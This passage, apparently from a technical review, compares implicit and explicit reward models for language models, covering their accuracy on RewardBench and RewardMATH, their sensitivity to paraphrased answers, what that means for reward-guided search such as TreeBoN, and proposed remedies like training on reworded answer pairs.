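The advantage on code is more convincing than the one on mathematics because it appeared with both training sets. The mathematics result is harder to interpret. The implicit models were far more accurate on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat than after training on mathematics, which suggests that something other than mathematical skill separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The two kinds of model tied on RewardMATH, the other mathematics test.

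Lin and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Their Gemma-2B models trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0 per cent with explicit rewards and 71.7 with implicit ones. When trained on Chatbot Arena instead, they scored 62.0 with explicit rewards and 73.6 with implicit ones. Neither kind of model seems reliably better when the subject changes. The mathematics-trained models' results on chat are consistent with this, since both kinds scored slightly below chance.

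### What does this mean for search?

In the paraphrasing test, GPT-4.1 rewrote both answers in each pair. A search that guides one model with another is similar, because every candidate is in the large model's wording rather than that of the training answers. If a search had to choose between two such answers, the implicit reward's accuracy of 57.9 per cent would beat a random choice by 7.9 points, and the explicit reward's 68.7 per cent would beat it by 18.7. The implicit reward would then give less than half of the explicit reward's benefit, assuming that mistakes are equally harmful in both cases.

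Lin and colleagues measured a related effect on finished models. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then had it write eight answers to each new prompt. They used either an explicit or an implicit reward to pick the best and worst answers, which became new training pairs. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1 per cent to 13.9 per cent with explicit rewards and to 11.1 per cent with implicit ones. The implicit reward still helped in choosing among new answers, but much less than the explicit one.

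All of these experiments scored complete answers, so applying their results to partial answers is an inference. The mechanism acts on each token, so the rewards of individual tokens should depend on wording at least as much as their total does. Suppose two candidate chunks give the same advice, one beginning "Blot the stain" and the other "Dab the mark". If only "blot" and "stain" appeared in preferred training answers, the search may keep the first chunk and drop the second, even if the second would have led to a better answer. Such preferences can affect the result each time the search drops chunks, and a wide beam search, which already tends to find overrated text, would have more wordings to choose from.

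TreeBoN's results suggest that explicit reward models can prune partial text badly. For chat answers, the evidence supports pruning with implicit rewards and making the final choice with an explicit model, as TreeBoN does, more than using an explicit model throughout the search. The case for using an explicit model to make the final choice is weaker for code.

### Proposed remedies

Gao and colleagues cite both Lin's and Razin's results as a warning for reasoning tasks, where a reward model may have to judge solutions in an unfamiliar format. Their prefix training improved results on ProcessBench, but that test changed the task as well as the format, so we can't tell from the gains whether the training reduces the dependence on wording.

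*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) attributes the poor generalization of token-level log-ratios to the noise that comes from dividing one final outcome among many tokens. It uses whole turns of a conversation instead. Larger units may well reduce that noise, but they alone are unlikely to remove the dependence on wording, because Razin and colleagues found it in the scores of complete answers.

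*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends Q-RM, the separately trained token-level model from the ProcessBench comparison, partly because it needs no reference model. But removing the reference model doesn't fix the wording problem by itself, since the implicit rewards in Razin's experiment did no better on reworded answers without one. Finding out whether Q-RM does better on new wording for some other reason would require a test on paraphrased answers.

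The learning-step analysis suggests a more direct remedy, adding reworded copies of both answers to the training pairs. Words such as "sure" would then be trained directly instead of only losing probability to "yes". This would require more training but leave the search unchanged, and it would help only with the kinds of rewording that the copies cover.
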